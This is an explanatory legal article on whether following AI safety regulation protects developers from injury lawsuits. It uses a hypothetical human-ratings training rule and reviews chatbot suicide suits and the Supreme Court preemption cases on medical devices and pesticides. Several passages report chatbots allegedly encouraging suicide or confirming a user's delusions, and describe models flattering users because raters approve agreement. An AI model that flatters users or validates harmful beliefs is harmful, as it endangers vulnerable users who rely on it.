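# Regulatory compliance as a liability shield for AI developers

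## Lawsuits over AI harm and legally required oversight methods

Regulatory compliance acts as a liability shield when following a government rule protects a company from paying the people its product injures. Makers of drugs, medical devices, pesticides and cars have argued for this protection in American courts for decades, winning some cases and losing others. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may soon be able to do the same, since legislatures have started to regulate how companies build and release the most capable models. The question is who pays when a model injures someone even though its developer trained and oversaw it as the law required.

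Regulation sets requirements in advance, and government agencies enforce them with fines and orders. Tort law applies after someone is injured and sues. If a legislature writes a safety rule without saying how compliance affects later lawsuits, judges have to decide.

### Tort liability and product liability

Tort liability is the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully injured. It is enforced through private lawsuits, and the person who sues (the plaintiff) does not need a contract with the company being sued (the defendant). Tort law can apply to AI even if no statute mentions AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including companies that develop, store or release AI models, owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk.

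The most general tort claim is negligence. To win, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that the breach caused the injury, and that the plaintiff suffered damage, meaning a loss that the law compensates.

A suit against an AI developer can fail at any of these points. One woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Causation can be even harder to prove. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the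 victim may never find out that AI was involved.

Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that make or sell products. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was dangerous because of its design, and in many states must also show that a safer, practical alternative existed. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company didn't tell users about a danger they needed to know about. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", meaning a company can owe damages even if it took all reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the label is only partly accurate. They describe a mix of standards, some strict and others close to negligence, that varies considerably from state to state.

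That variation exists because US tort law is mostly state law. State judges made most of it, case by case, and state legislatures can change it. Federal courts hear many tort suits but generally apply state law. The same injury from the same model could therefore lead to damages in one state but not in another. States already differ in this way over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

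Injury suits are usually brought under state law. The Constitution places federal law above conflicting state law, so a federal safety rule can sometimes displace a state tort claim altogether, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption would be a large change for AI in particular, because so little other law applies. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the advance regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way AI is governed until that changes.

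### Training on human ratings as a required method

An oversight method is a procedure by which people, or AI systems acting for them, judge and correct a model's behavior during training or before release. One common method is training on human ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read several of a model's answers to the same question and mark the better ones. The developer trains a scoring program to imitate their judgments, then adjusts the model until its answers score well. The resulting model tends to give answers that people approve of, which are usually but not always right or safe.

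Suppose a federal agency requires developers of large models to train them on human ratings, under a protocol that fixes the number of raters, the instructions they receive, and how the developer uses their scores. (No such rule exists.) A developer follows the protocol exactly. Three years later, researchers have found a safer method, and people in the field know about it, including the developer's own engineers. The developer keeps using the old one. A model trained with the old method then gives a user confident but wrong medical advice, of a kind that raters tended to approve and that the newer method would probably have caught. The user follows the advice and is seriously injured.

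The user could sue for negligence, arguing that a reasonable developer would have switched to the newer method. The user could also claim a design defect, citing that method as the safer alternative, or claim that the developer should have warned people about a weakness it knew of. The developer would answer each claim by saying that it trained the model as the law required. This answer is more convincing against the first two claims, which concern the choice of training method, than against the third, because a rule about training would not ordinarily stop a company from telling users what its model gets wrong.

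Whether the developer was at fault also depends a good deal on how the agency wrote the rule. If the rule set a minimum standard, the developer was free to do more and could have added the newer method to the old one, but chose not to. If it set an exact standard, which forbids departures without the regulator's approval, switching methods without that approval would have broken the law. Any fault by the developer would then lie in not asking for approval or in releasing the model at all.

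### What state frontier AI laws require

Existing law is a long way from the example. Three state measures come closest to regulating how companies develop frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, compares all three with a draft federal bill. (The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by then, but the bill was still awaiting signature.) They cover models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and their main requirements are these:

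- Large developers must write and publish a safety framework. It covers the thresholds at which they consider a risk catastrophic, the steps they take to reduce such risks, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and their internal governance.
- Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, with its intended uses, its restrictions and a account of how they assessed its risks.
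- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.
- Illinois would also require large developers to undergo audits by independent third parties.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations under the other two measures.

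None of the duties on this list specifies a training method. A company could train its models on human ratings, on another AI system's ratings or with a technique not yet published, and still meet them all. The state requires the developer to describe its precautions and to report when something goes wrong. So a developer facing an injury suit today cannot argue that California required it to use a particular training method. It can make only the weaker argument that it published a framework and followed it.

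Even that argument would be incomplete, because the frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from a single incident. A company might manage the danger of a large cyberattack very well and still be careless about what its chatbot tells an unhappy teenager. Most of the injury suits now in court are about what chatbots told individual users, and compliance with the frameworks is poor evidence that a company took care to prevent that kind of harm.

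### Injury suits against chatbot makers

The first suit to draw wide attention was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, the app's two founders, and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with the app's chatbots.

Product liability applies to such an app only if the app is a "product", which was an open question. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The federal trial court in Garcia's case took a different view in 2025, when it ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. It treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison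 Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

That ruling came from one trial court at an early stage, and the parties settled before a jury could test the claims. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Its difficulties illustrate a limit on tort law unrelated to compliance, because an injured person can collect only what the defendant has.

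In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT caused the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case file, they claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Their design claim includes the allegation, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the Raines can prove this, they will not have to speculate about whether a safer design was possible.

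In February 2026 the court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raines' case is one of them. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product is a central question in these cases too. OpenAI argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families answer that the company made defective design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety. Their negligence claims do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, so they would keep those claims even if OpenAI won the point.

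The attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI in mid-October 2026, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the eight complaints. The main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and a second is that it collected children's data without proper consent. The states also object to the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, meaning their tendency to flatter and agree with users. This is related to the human-ratings example, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make models more sycophantic. A law that required developers to keep using this method could therefore perpetuate the problem.

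### The effects that compliance can have

No law prescribed the training methods of the defendants in these suits. If one had, a court could treat a developer's compliance in any of five ways, from giving it no weight to ending the case because of it.

| Effect of compliance | What the court does | Result in the human-ratings example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It treats obedience as irrelevant to the claim. | The developer pays if the user proves the claim. |
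| Evidence | It lets the jury weigh obedience along with everything else. | The user can reply that a careful developer would have switched to the safer method. |
| Rebuttable presumption | It must conclude that the developer took due care unless the user disproves it. | The user needs proof strong enough to overcome the presumption, perhaps internal messages about the old method's faults. |
| Complete defense | It rejects the claim once the developer proves that it followed the rule. | The safer method makes no difference. |
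| Preemption | It holds that federal law displaces the state tort claim. | The user has no state claim over the choice of method, however strong the proof. |

Strict liability comes closest to the first row, because it does not depend on the developer's care. Negligence usually falls in the second row. Unless a legislature has said otherwise, van der Merwe and colleagues write, courts typically treat compliance as "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. A presumption or a complete defense normally requires a statute, and some legislators have proposed such statutes for AI. Lawyers call both of these compliance defenses, because following a regulation defeats a tort claim, wholly or presumptively, instead of merely counting as evidence of care.

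A complete defense and preemption both defeat an injured user's claim, leaving the cost of the injury with the user or the user's insurer. A state legislature can write a complete defense into the state's tort law and repeal it later, but it cannot undo preemption, which comes from federal law. Courts sometimes find preemption even where Congress never mentioned lawsuits, so a federal training rule might block injury claims that its drafters never considered.

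## Compliance as evidence of reasonable care

Breaking a safety rule usually hurts a defendant in court more than obeying one helps. In most states, a violation can establish negligence by itself, while compliance is only evidence that the defendant took reasonable care.

### The rule in the Restatements

The standard wording comes from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often adopt them.

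Under the rule of negligence per se, set out in section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a defendant is negligent if it violates a statute without an excuse, the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened, and the victim belongs to the group that the statute protects. The plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the injury. Section 15 lists the excuses, which include that obeying the statute would have created a greater risk of physical harm than disobeying it. A developer that dropped a required training method for a safer one might therefore have an excuse in an injury suit, even if the regulator fined it. A few states are more lenient. In Massachusetts, under the model jury instruction *Negligence* (2009), a violation is only some evidence of negligence.

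Compliance carries less weight. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, notes that lawyers usually trace this rule to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, a Supreme Court case from 1892. The railroad had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing. The Court held that this did not settle whether it had been careful, because a legislature cannot decide in advance what every crossing will need. Three Restatement provisions now cover the point:

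- Section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) allows a jury to find a compliant defendant negligent "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions".
- Section 4 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability (1998) lets a jury consider compliance when it decides whether a product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a defect. A violation, by contrast, makes the product defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses.
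- Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) on physical harm (2010) treats compliance as evidence of care and leaves the jury free to find that the defendant should have done more. It makes one exception. A defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that it could take only by breaking a statute.

In the human-ratings example, the exception would help the developer if the training rule were an exact standard, because the developer could not lawfully have switched methods on its own. It would not help if the rule were a minimum standard.

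States disagree about whether to admit evidence of compliance in strict liability cases, where the defendant's care is not supposed to matter. Most let the jury hear it because it may bear on whether the design was reasonably safe. But in Pennsylvania, Justice Mundy (2023), announcing the judgment of the state Supreme Court, concluded that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in such cases. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin) places Pennsylvania in "a decided minority". A developer facing only a strict liability claim there might be unable to tell the jury that a training rule existed.

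### Why obeying a rule counts for less

The usual explanation is that most safety regulations set minimum standards. Falling below the minimum is careless by definition, but a company that meets it may still have done too little.

Geistfeld illustrates the logic with the test that courts commonly apply to product designs. A company must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of injury, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose a product poses two risks, PL<sub>1</sub> and PL<sub>2</sub>, and the regulator considered only the first. The regulator required a precaution with burden B<sub>1</sub>, having decided that B<sub>1</sub> < PL<sub>1</sub>. A court can fully accept that decision and still find that the company should have taken a larger precaution with burden B<sub>2</sub>, because B<sub>2</sub> < PL<sub>1</sub> +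 PL<sub>2</sub>. For instance, an agency's training rule meant to stop models from helping with weapons might do little about bad medical advice.

Critics have objected since the 1980s that courts give too little weight to regulators' decisions. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that an agency has specialized expertise and can consider a product's overall effects, while a jury sees only the case in front of it. The study also warned that adding liability to regulation could discourage useful activities, and it proposed a broader compliance defense. Geistfeld replies that courts can defer fully to what a regulator decided without assuming that it decided everything. This seems right, but it leaves the practical difficulty of working out what the regulator considered.

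### *The T.J. Hooper* and outdated rules

A rule can also be a poor guide to reasonable care because it is old. Courts have dealt with a similar problem with industry custom, and the leading case concerns radios on tugboats.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. The day before, the weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast in the morning and a worse one in the evening. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning report. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast, because their owner had not supplied radios and the masters' personal sets were not working.

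In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking radio receivers, even though only one towing line supplied them and the owner had done what most of its competitors did. A suitable set cost little, worked reasonably well and warned of dangers that a tug could learn about in no other way. Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A statute on ships' radios made no difference, because it required a transmitter for calling for help, and the tugs had needed a receiver to get news.

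The same reasoning applies to an outdated rule. A developer that keeps using a required method after a cheap and proven improvement appears is in much the same position as the tug owner, at least if the rule allows improvements. Courts do have more reason to respect a regulation than a custom, because a regulator is supposed to protect the public, whereas an industry has an interest in keeping its own standards low. But that reason weakens as the regulation ages, because the regulator cannot have weighed a precaution that did not exist when it wrote the rule.

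A single New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, treats both custom and regulation as evidence of ordinary care, but neither as conclusive. A balcony case from the same state, published by NMOneSource, shows how this can work with an old rule. The building dated from 1982, and the gaps in its railing were just under nine inches, the maximum under the building code of the time. Later editions of the code followed. The trial court refused to instruct the jury on negligence per se but let it decide whether the owner had been negligent in the ordinary sense. The old code did not block the claim, but the jury found that the owner had not been negligent.

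### When compliance is close to conclusive

Courts sometimes accept compliance as enough to show reasonable care. Under a comment to section 4 of the products liability Restatement, this may be appropriate when the rule is recent, it addresses the specific design or warning at issue, and the regulator adopted it after a thorough and expert process. Under section 288C, compliance is not enough if special circumstances would lead a reasonable company to do more. A railroad that knows of an unusual danger at one crossing cannot rely on a rule for ordinary crossings, and a developer that knows of an unusual weakness in its model is in a similar position.

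Geistfeld goes further than the Restatement, arguing that a court should always reject the claim if the regulator considered all the relevant risks and precautions and nothing important has changed since. Some invented figures show how much depends on the last condition. Suppose a regulator considered requiring doctors to review a model's medical answers during training. It estimated that the review would cost $50 million and prevent $30 million in injuries, so it left the review out of the rule. An injured user should then lose if the only argument is that the developer ought to have hired the doctors. Any of three changes would reopen the question:

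- **New technology.** Researchers develop another method that prevents the same injuries for $10 million. The regulator never considered it, and it costs less than the harm it prevents.
- **Lower cost.** The price of the doctors' review falls to $20 million.
- **New knowledge of risk.** Researchers find that bad medical advice causes a further $25 million in injuries, which the review would also prevent. The total is now $55 million, more than the review costs.

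The human-ratings example is a case of new technology. Training methods change quickly, so a rule on them would be especially prone to this problem, and a three-year-old rule may not count as recent.

The defendant has to prove that the regulator meant to settle the whole safety question. Geistfeld thinks this burden is fair because few agencies can settle that question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees products that account for about 25 cents of every dollar American consumers spend, and an FDA subcommittee reported in 2007 that the agency had "serious scientific deficiencies". A new AI regulator would probably find it at least as hard to consider every risk of a general-purpose model.

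### Voluntary standards

Since no American law yet prescribes a training method, AI developers are more likely to point to voluntary standards. Two prominent ones are the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization. Both concern how an organization manages AI risks.

Industry standards and advisory guidelines do not bind a developer by themselves, but a court can admit them as evidence of what careful companies do. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc cites a South Carolina decision that called industry standards "often highly probative" of the standard of care, and a federal decision from Florida that admitted advisory guidelines but held that they were not conclusive. Compliance with a standard can decide a case. According to Primerus (2017), a network of law firms,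 a federal court in Virginia ruled for the defendant before trial in *Norris v. Excel Industries* because the defendant had complied with an American National Standards Institute standard.

Fryc concludes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases. But the cited decisions are older than the NIST framework and involved a school district and a cruise line. They make it likely that courts will admit the AI frameworks as evidence, but they don't show how much weight juries will give them. The frameworks are also fairly general, so a developer can follow a sound process for identifying and managing risks and still choose a poor training method. In the human-ratings example, proof that the developer followed NIST's framework would therefore not settle the main question.

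State law is making these standards more important. California requires large developers to disclose whether and how they incorporate national and international standards, and some states, including Texas, go further and make compliance with such standards a defense. A developer can use its published commitments to show that it had a serious safety program, but a plaintiff can also use them to show that the developer didn't follow that program.

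### Punitive damages

Compliance can also affect how much a losing defendant pays. Ordinary damages compensate the victim, and punitive damages come on top of that to punish especially bad conduct. A company that followed accepted standards can argue that it acted in good faith, and Fryc finds that state and federal courts have generally been receptive to this argument.

The exceptions, where compliance did not protect the company, involve manufacturers that knew they should have done more. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company knew that a risk remained but neither fixed it nor warned people. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Ford* (1995), the manufacturer had knowingly endangered people.

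The developer in the human-ratings example has a similar weakness, because its own engineers knew about the safer method. The case would be more like *Moseley* if internal messages show that the developer kept the old method to save money, and more like *Flax* if they show that it knew about the confident medical errors and told nobody. Ramakrishnan likewise suggests that punitive damages may be warranted when a developer releases a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk, although the threat of liability can also discourage developers from looking for such risks.

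### Proving that the newer method was required

If the training rule is a minimum standard and the injured user sues for negligence, the user first has to show that the newer method was available and that the developer knew or should have known about it. Evidence that a competitor had already adopted the method would help a great deal. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one towing line's use of radios was enough for Hand to conclude that the others had been "too slack".

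The user must then show that the method was worth its burden, including the cost of retraining and any loss in the model's usefulness. Unlike a radio on a tug, a method that reduced bad medical advice by making the model refuse most medical questions would have a serious drawback.

Causation may be the hardest part. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sought shelter if he had received a forecast like the evening one. A model cannot testify about what it would have done, and the effect of a training method is usually known only as an average. If the newer method reduces dangerous medical errors by 30 percent, there is only about a 30 percent chance, without further evidence, that it would have prevented this one. The user normally has to show that prevention was more likely than not. To get better evidence, an expert could train a second model with the newer method and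 give it the same conversation many times. But the experiment would be expensive, and probably only the developer has the data and computing power to do it properly.

Even a plaintiff who obtains the right internal documents may struggle to find an expert able and willing to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. The organizations that test models for dangerous capabilities also depend on developers for access. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, suggests that audits and disclosures could help victims trace what happened and help developers show that their processes were defensible.

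These difficulties probably make compliance more persuasive in AI cases than the formal rule implies. The developer can show the jury a government rule and records proving compliance, while the user has to respond with a technical argument about a method the jurors have never heard of. Curtis writes in *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant's Compliance with Government Regulations* that jury research shows jurors give such evidence significant weight. This is a practicing lawyer's summary and does not concern AI, but it suggests that compliance can help a defendant considerably even where it is not legally conclusive.

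### Inferring negligence from a model's behavior

Ramakrishnan proposes a way around part of this problem. If a plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the court would let the jury infer that the developer was careless, without expert testimony or other proof of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan gives two extreme examples, a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself and one that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to murder him.

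The idea extends res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old negligence doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. Product liability has a similar doctrine for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers two possible tests for AI. One would cover behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, and the other behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

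One objection is that plaintiffs would investigate less if they no longer had to prove what went wrong, so the public would learn less about how developers manage risk. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs would also have a reason to keep investigating, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages they receive. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

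It is uncertain whether the proposal would help the user in the human-ratings example. The first test probably would not apply, because giving wrong medical advice is not normally a crime and even careful doctors make mistakes. The second might apply if the advice was so plainly dangerous that no user would expect it from a working product. Even then, the user would gain only an inference of negligence. The developer could try to rebut it, and an obvious first argument would be that it complied with the training rule.

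## Express preemption in medical device and pesticide cases

Express preemption occurs when a clause in a federal statute bars states from imposing certain laws. It can end a case before a jury hears it, whereas if compliance is only evidence, a jury can still decide that the developer should have done more. Congress wrote nearly identical clauses for medical devices and pesticides, and the Supreme Court has interpreted them in four main cases. The manufacturers won two and lost two, largely because regulators had reviewed some products much more closely than others.

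### How courts read a preemption clause

The FDA regulates medical devices under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. That law's preemption clause bars states from imposing any device requirement that relates to safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), whose preemption clause has almost the same wording but covers only "labeling or packaging".

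To decide whether such a clause blocks an injury claim, a court asks three questions:

1. Does the clause cover the state duty that the plaintiff relies on?
2. Has the federal government imposed a specific requirement on this product?
3. Would the claim demand something different from that requirement, or something more?

The clause blocks the claim only if every answer is yes.

Neither clause mentions lawsuits, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a duty under tort law counts as a "requirement." In a separate opinion in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Justice Breyer argued that it can. He imagined a federal rule requiring a 2-inch wire in hearing aids, which would displace a state regulation requiring a 1-inch wire. A jury verdict that a manufacturer was negligent for not using a 1-inch wire would have the same effect on the manufacturer as the state regulation, and Breyer saw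 no reason to give one jury more power than a state legislature.

A majority adopted this view in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). Justice Scalia's opinion added that juries are poorly placed to judge a device's design, because they see the patient it injured and not the patients it helped.

### Clearance and approval of medical devices

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker made by Medtronic. It failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. She and her husband sued for negligence and strict liability, and Medtronic argued that federal law preempted their claims.

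The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead through 510(k) clearance, because it was "substantially equivalent" to devices on the market before the 1976 law. Congress had allowed those older devices to stay on sale until the FDA could review them, and it created this route so that their makers wouldn't have a monopoly in the meantime. The agency compares the new device with an old one, which may never have had a safety review itself. In *Lohr*, the FDA had warned Medtronic that clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

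The Court allowed the design claims to proceed because the FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form. Medtronic also pointed to federal labeling and manufacturing rules, but these were very general and applied to nearly all devices. One required manufacturers to have an "adequate organizational structure". The Court contrasted such rules with a case in which the government had weighed the competing interests on a particular question and written its conclusion into a specific mandate.

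The catheter in *Riegel* had gone through premarket approval, a much harder route to market. Charles Riegel's doctor used it in a heavily calcified artery, which the label advised against, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture. The Court ruled for Medtronic by 8 to 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the holding bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in everything from design and testing to marketing, to the extent that the claims go beyond the federal requirements.

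| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA decides | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to an exempt older one | Whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Average review time | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Changes to the device afterwards | It must remain substantially equivalent | Changes that affect safety or effectiveness need FDA permission |
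| Devices in 2005 | 3,148 | 32 |
| Injury claims over the design | Can proceed in *Lohr* | Preempted in *Riegel* |

The longer review mattered because it required the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefits against its probable risks before approving it. The agency may accept large risks for a large benefit. It once approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. A jury that called such a pump unreasonably dangerous would be rejecting a tradeoff the FDA had deliberately made, whereas the FDA had made no such tradeoff in Lohr's case.

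The manufacturer's freedom to change the product also mattered. A company with premarket approval has to build the device almost exactly as its application described, so its own design becomes a standard that binds only that company.

Geistfeld's argument about compliance as evidence also rests on deference to the regulator's decision, but it lets a court reopen the question when technology or knowledge changes. The ruling in *Riegel* contains no such condition, though Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, pointed out that the Court had not decided how to treat defects discovered after approval.

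Ginsburg objected mainly that Congress never meant to end these lawsuits. It passed the 1976 law after a series of device failures, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive used by about 2.2 million American women that caused serious infections and several deaths. California had responded in 1970 by requiring state approval of new devices. Ginsburg argued that Congress wrote the preemption clause to bring state approval systems like California's under federal control. Justice Stevens agreed with this history but voted for Medtronic because he read the text as covering more than Congress had foreseen.

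Congress could repeat this with AI. A clause meant to preempt only conflicting state AI statutes might also block injury suits if it used the word "requirement."

### A pesticide label that the EPA had not checked

In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), 29 Texas peanut farmers alleged that a Dow weed killer called Strongarm had ruined their crops. The label recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown". According to the farmers, Dow knew or should have known that it stunted peanuts in soil with a pH of 7.0 or more, which is typical of western Texas. Before the next growing season, Dow obtained EPA approval for a new label in three states, warning against use on soil with a pH of 7.2 or greater.

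The EPA had registered Strongarm without checking whether the product worked or harmed crops. In 1978, Congress had allowed the agency to skip that part of the review so it could focus on dangers to health and the environment. The agency had therefore never decided whether the peanut recommendation was accurate.

The Court made two rulings that limit preemption. First, FIFRA's clause covers only requirements for labeling and packaging, so it did not preempt the farmers' claims for defective design, defective manufacture, negligent testing and breach of an express warranty. A lower court had dismissed those claims because losing them would push Dow to change its label. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a requirement is a rule that a company must obey, and a verdict that merely gives the company a reason to change something is not a requirement.

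The other ruling concerned claims for fraud and failure to warn, which do set standards for labels, but the clause preempts a state duty only if it differs from the federal one. FIFRA prohibits "misbranded" pesticides, including those whose labels are misleading or lack necessary warnings. If Texas law required no more than FIFRA does, the farmers could sue under it. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to compare the two standards.

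### The Roundup decision

Plaintiffs with cancer used the same reasoning against Monsanto, which makes the weed killer Roundup. They argued that state law and FIFRA both required adequate warnings, so a suit over a missing cancer warning added no new requirement. Most courts accepted this argument, but a federal appeals court in Philadelphia did not. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement on June 25, 2026, when it ruled 7 to 2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

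John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019. The jury found that the company should have warned him and awarded him $1.25 million.

The EPA first approved Roundup's label, without a cancer warning, in 1974. In 1991 it concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and it repeated that conclusion several times, including in a review after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agreed. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate.

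Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion applies the three questions in order:

- **The clause covers the claim.** A duty to warn on a label is a state labeling requirement, as both sides agreed.
- **The EPA imposed a specific requirement.** Before registering a pesticide, the agency must determine that its label contains every necessary health warning. The manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change.
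- **The claim demanded more.** Durnell wanted a cancer warning, and the approved label had none.

Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive". He reasoned that because the two preemption clauses are nearly identical, the EPA's approval of a pesticide label creates a federal requirement just as the FDA's approval of a device does. The majority distinguished *Bates* because the EPA had not reviewed whether Strongarm worked, whereas it does review whether pesticides are safe. Kavanaugh thought the argument that Missouri law and FIFRA both required adequate warnings was framed at "far too high a level of generality", because almost any claim could survive on that basis and the clause would have no effect.

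The two sides also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without the EPA's approval. Justice Jackson, whose dissent Justice Gorsuch joined, found that the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings at least six times as "minor modifications", without prior approval. One of those manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's parent company. The majority replied in footnote 5 that EPA regulations require approval for any warning about a product's hazards. It added in the same footnote that even if Monsanto could have added the warning on its own, the EPA had not required it, so a state rule requiring it would still be "in addition to" federal law.

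Footnote 5 could matter a good deal for AI, because under it a state court could not hold a developer to more than the federal minimum standard, even if the developer was free to exceed that standard. The footnote's reasoning depends on the regulator having examined the particular risk, as the EPA had examined cancer. It probably does not extend to a question that the regulator never considered, since the majority still treated *Bates* as good law.

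Jackson mainly argued that approving a label does not create a requirement. Under FIFRA, registration is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance, which others can rebut, and it is never a defense to an offense under the act. On this view, the real federal requirement is the ban on misbranding, which continues after registration and which Missouri law merely duplicated. As an example, Jackson noted that the EPA approved a label for one version of Roundup in 1999, soon found that the product could leak onto people who followed the directions, and penalized Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

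The majority answered that the provision about defenses concerns EPA enforcement, not state lawsuits. It also relied on the government's statement in court that the EPA does not bring misbranding cases against companies for using approved labels. The majority did not discuss the leak case, which seems hard to reconcile with that statement. In an AI law, a provision that approval is no defense to a federal offense will probably not protect injury suits, so a legislature that wants to keep those suits should mention them.

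Justice Thomas joined the majority but questioned in a separate opinion whether an agency's decisions can displace state law, since the Constitution gives that power to "Laws," which Congress makes. No other justice joined that opinion.

### Evidence that appears after approval

Durnell also raised the problem of regulatory lag. An agency approves a label, new evidence of danger appears, and the old label stays in use. The majority thought that FIFRA already dealt with this in several ways:

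- Manufacturers must tell the EPA about new information on harmful effects, and those that do not face civil and criminal penalties.
- The EPA can demand more data, require new warnings or cancel a registration. It can suspend one immediately if that is necessary to prevent an imminent hazard.
- The EPA must formally review every registration every 15 years.
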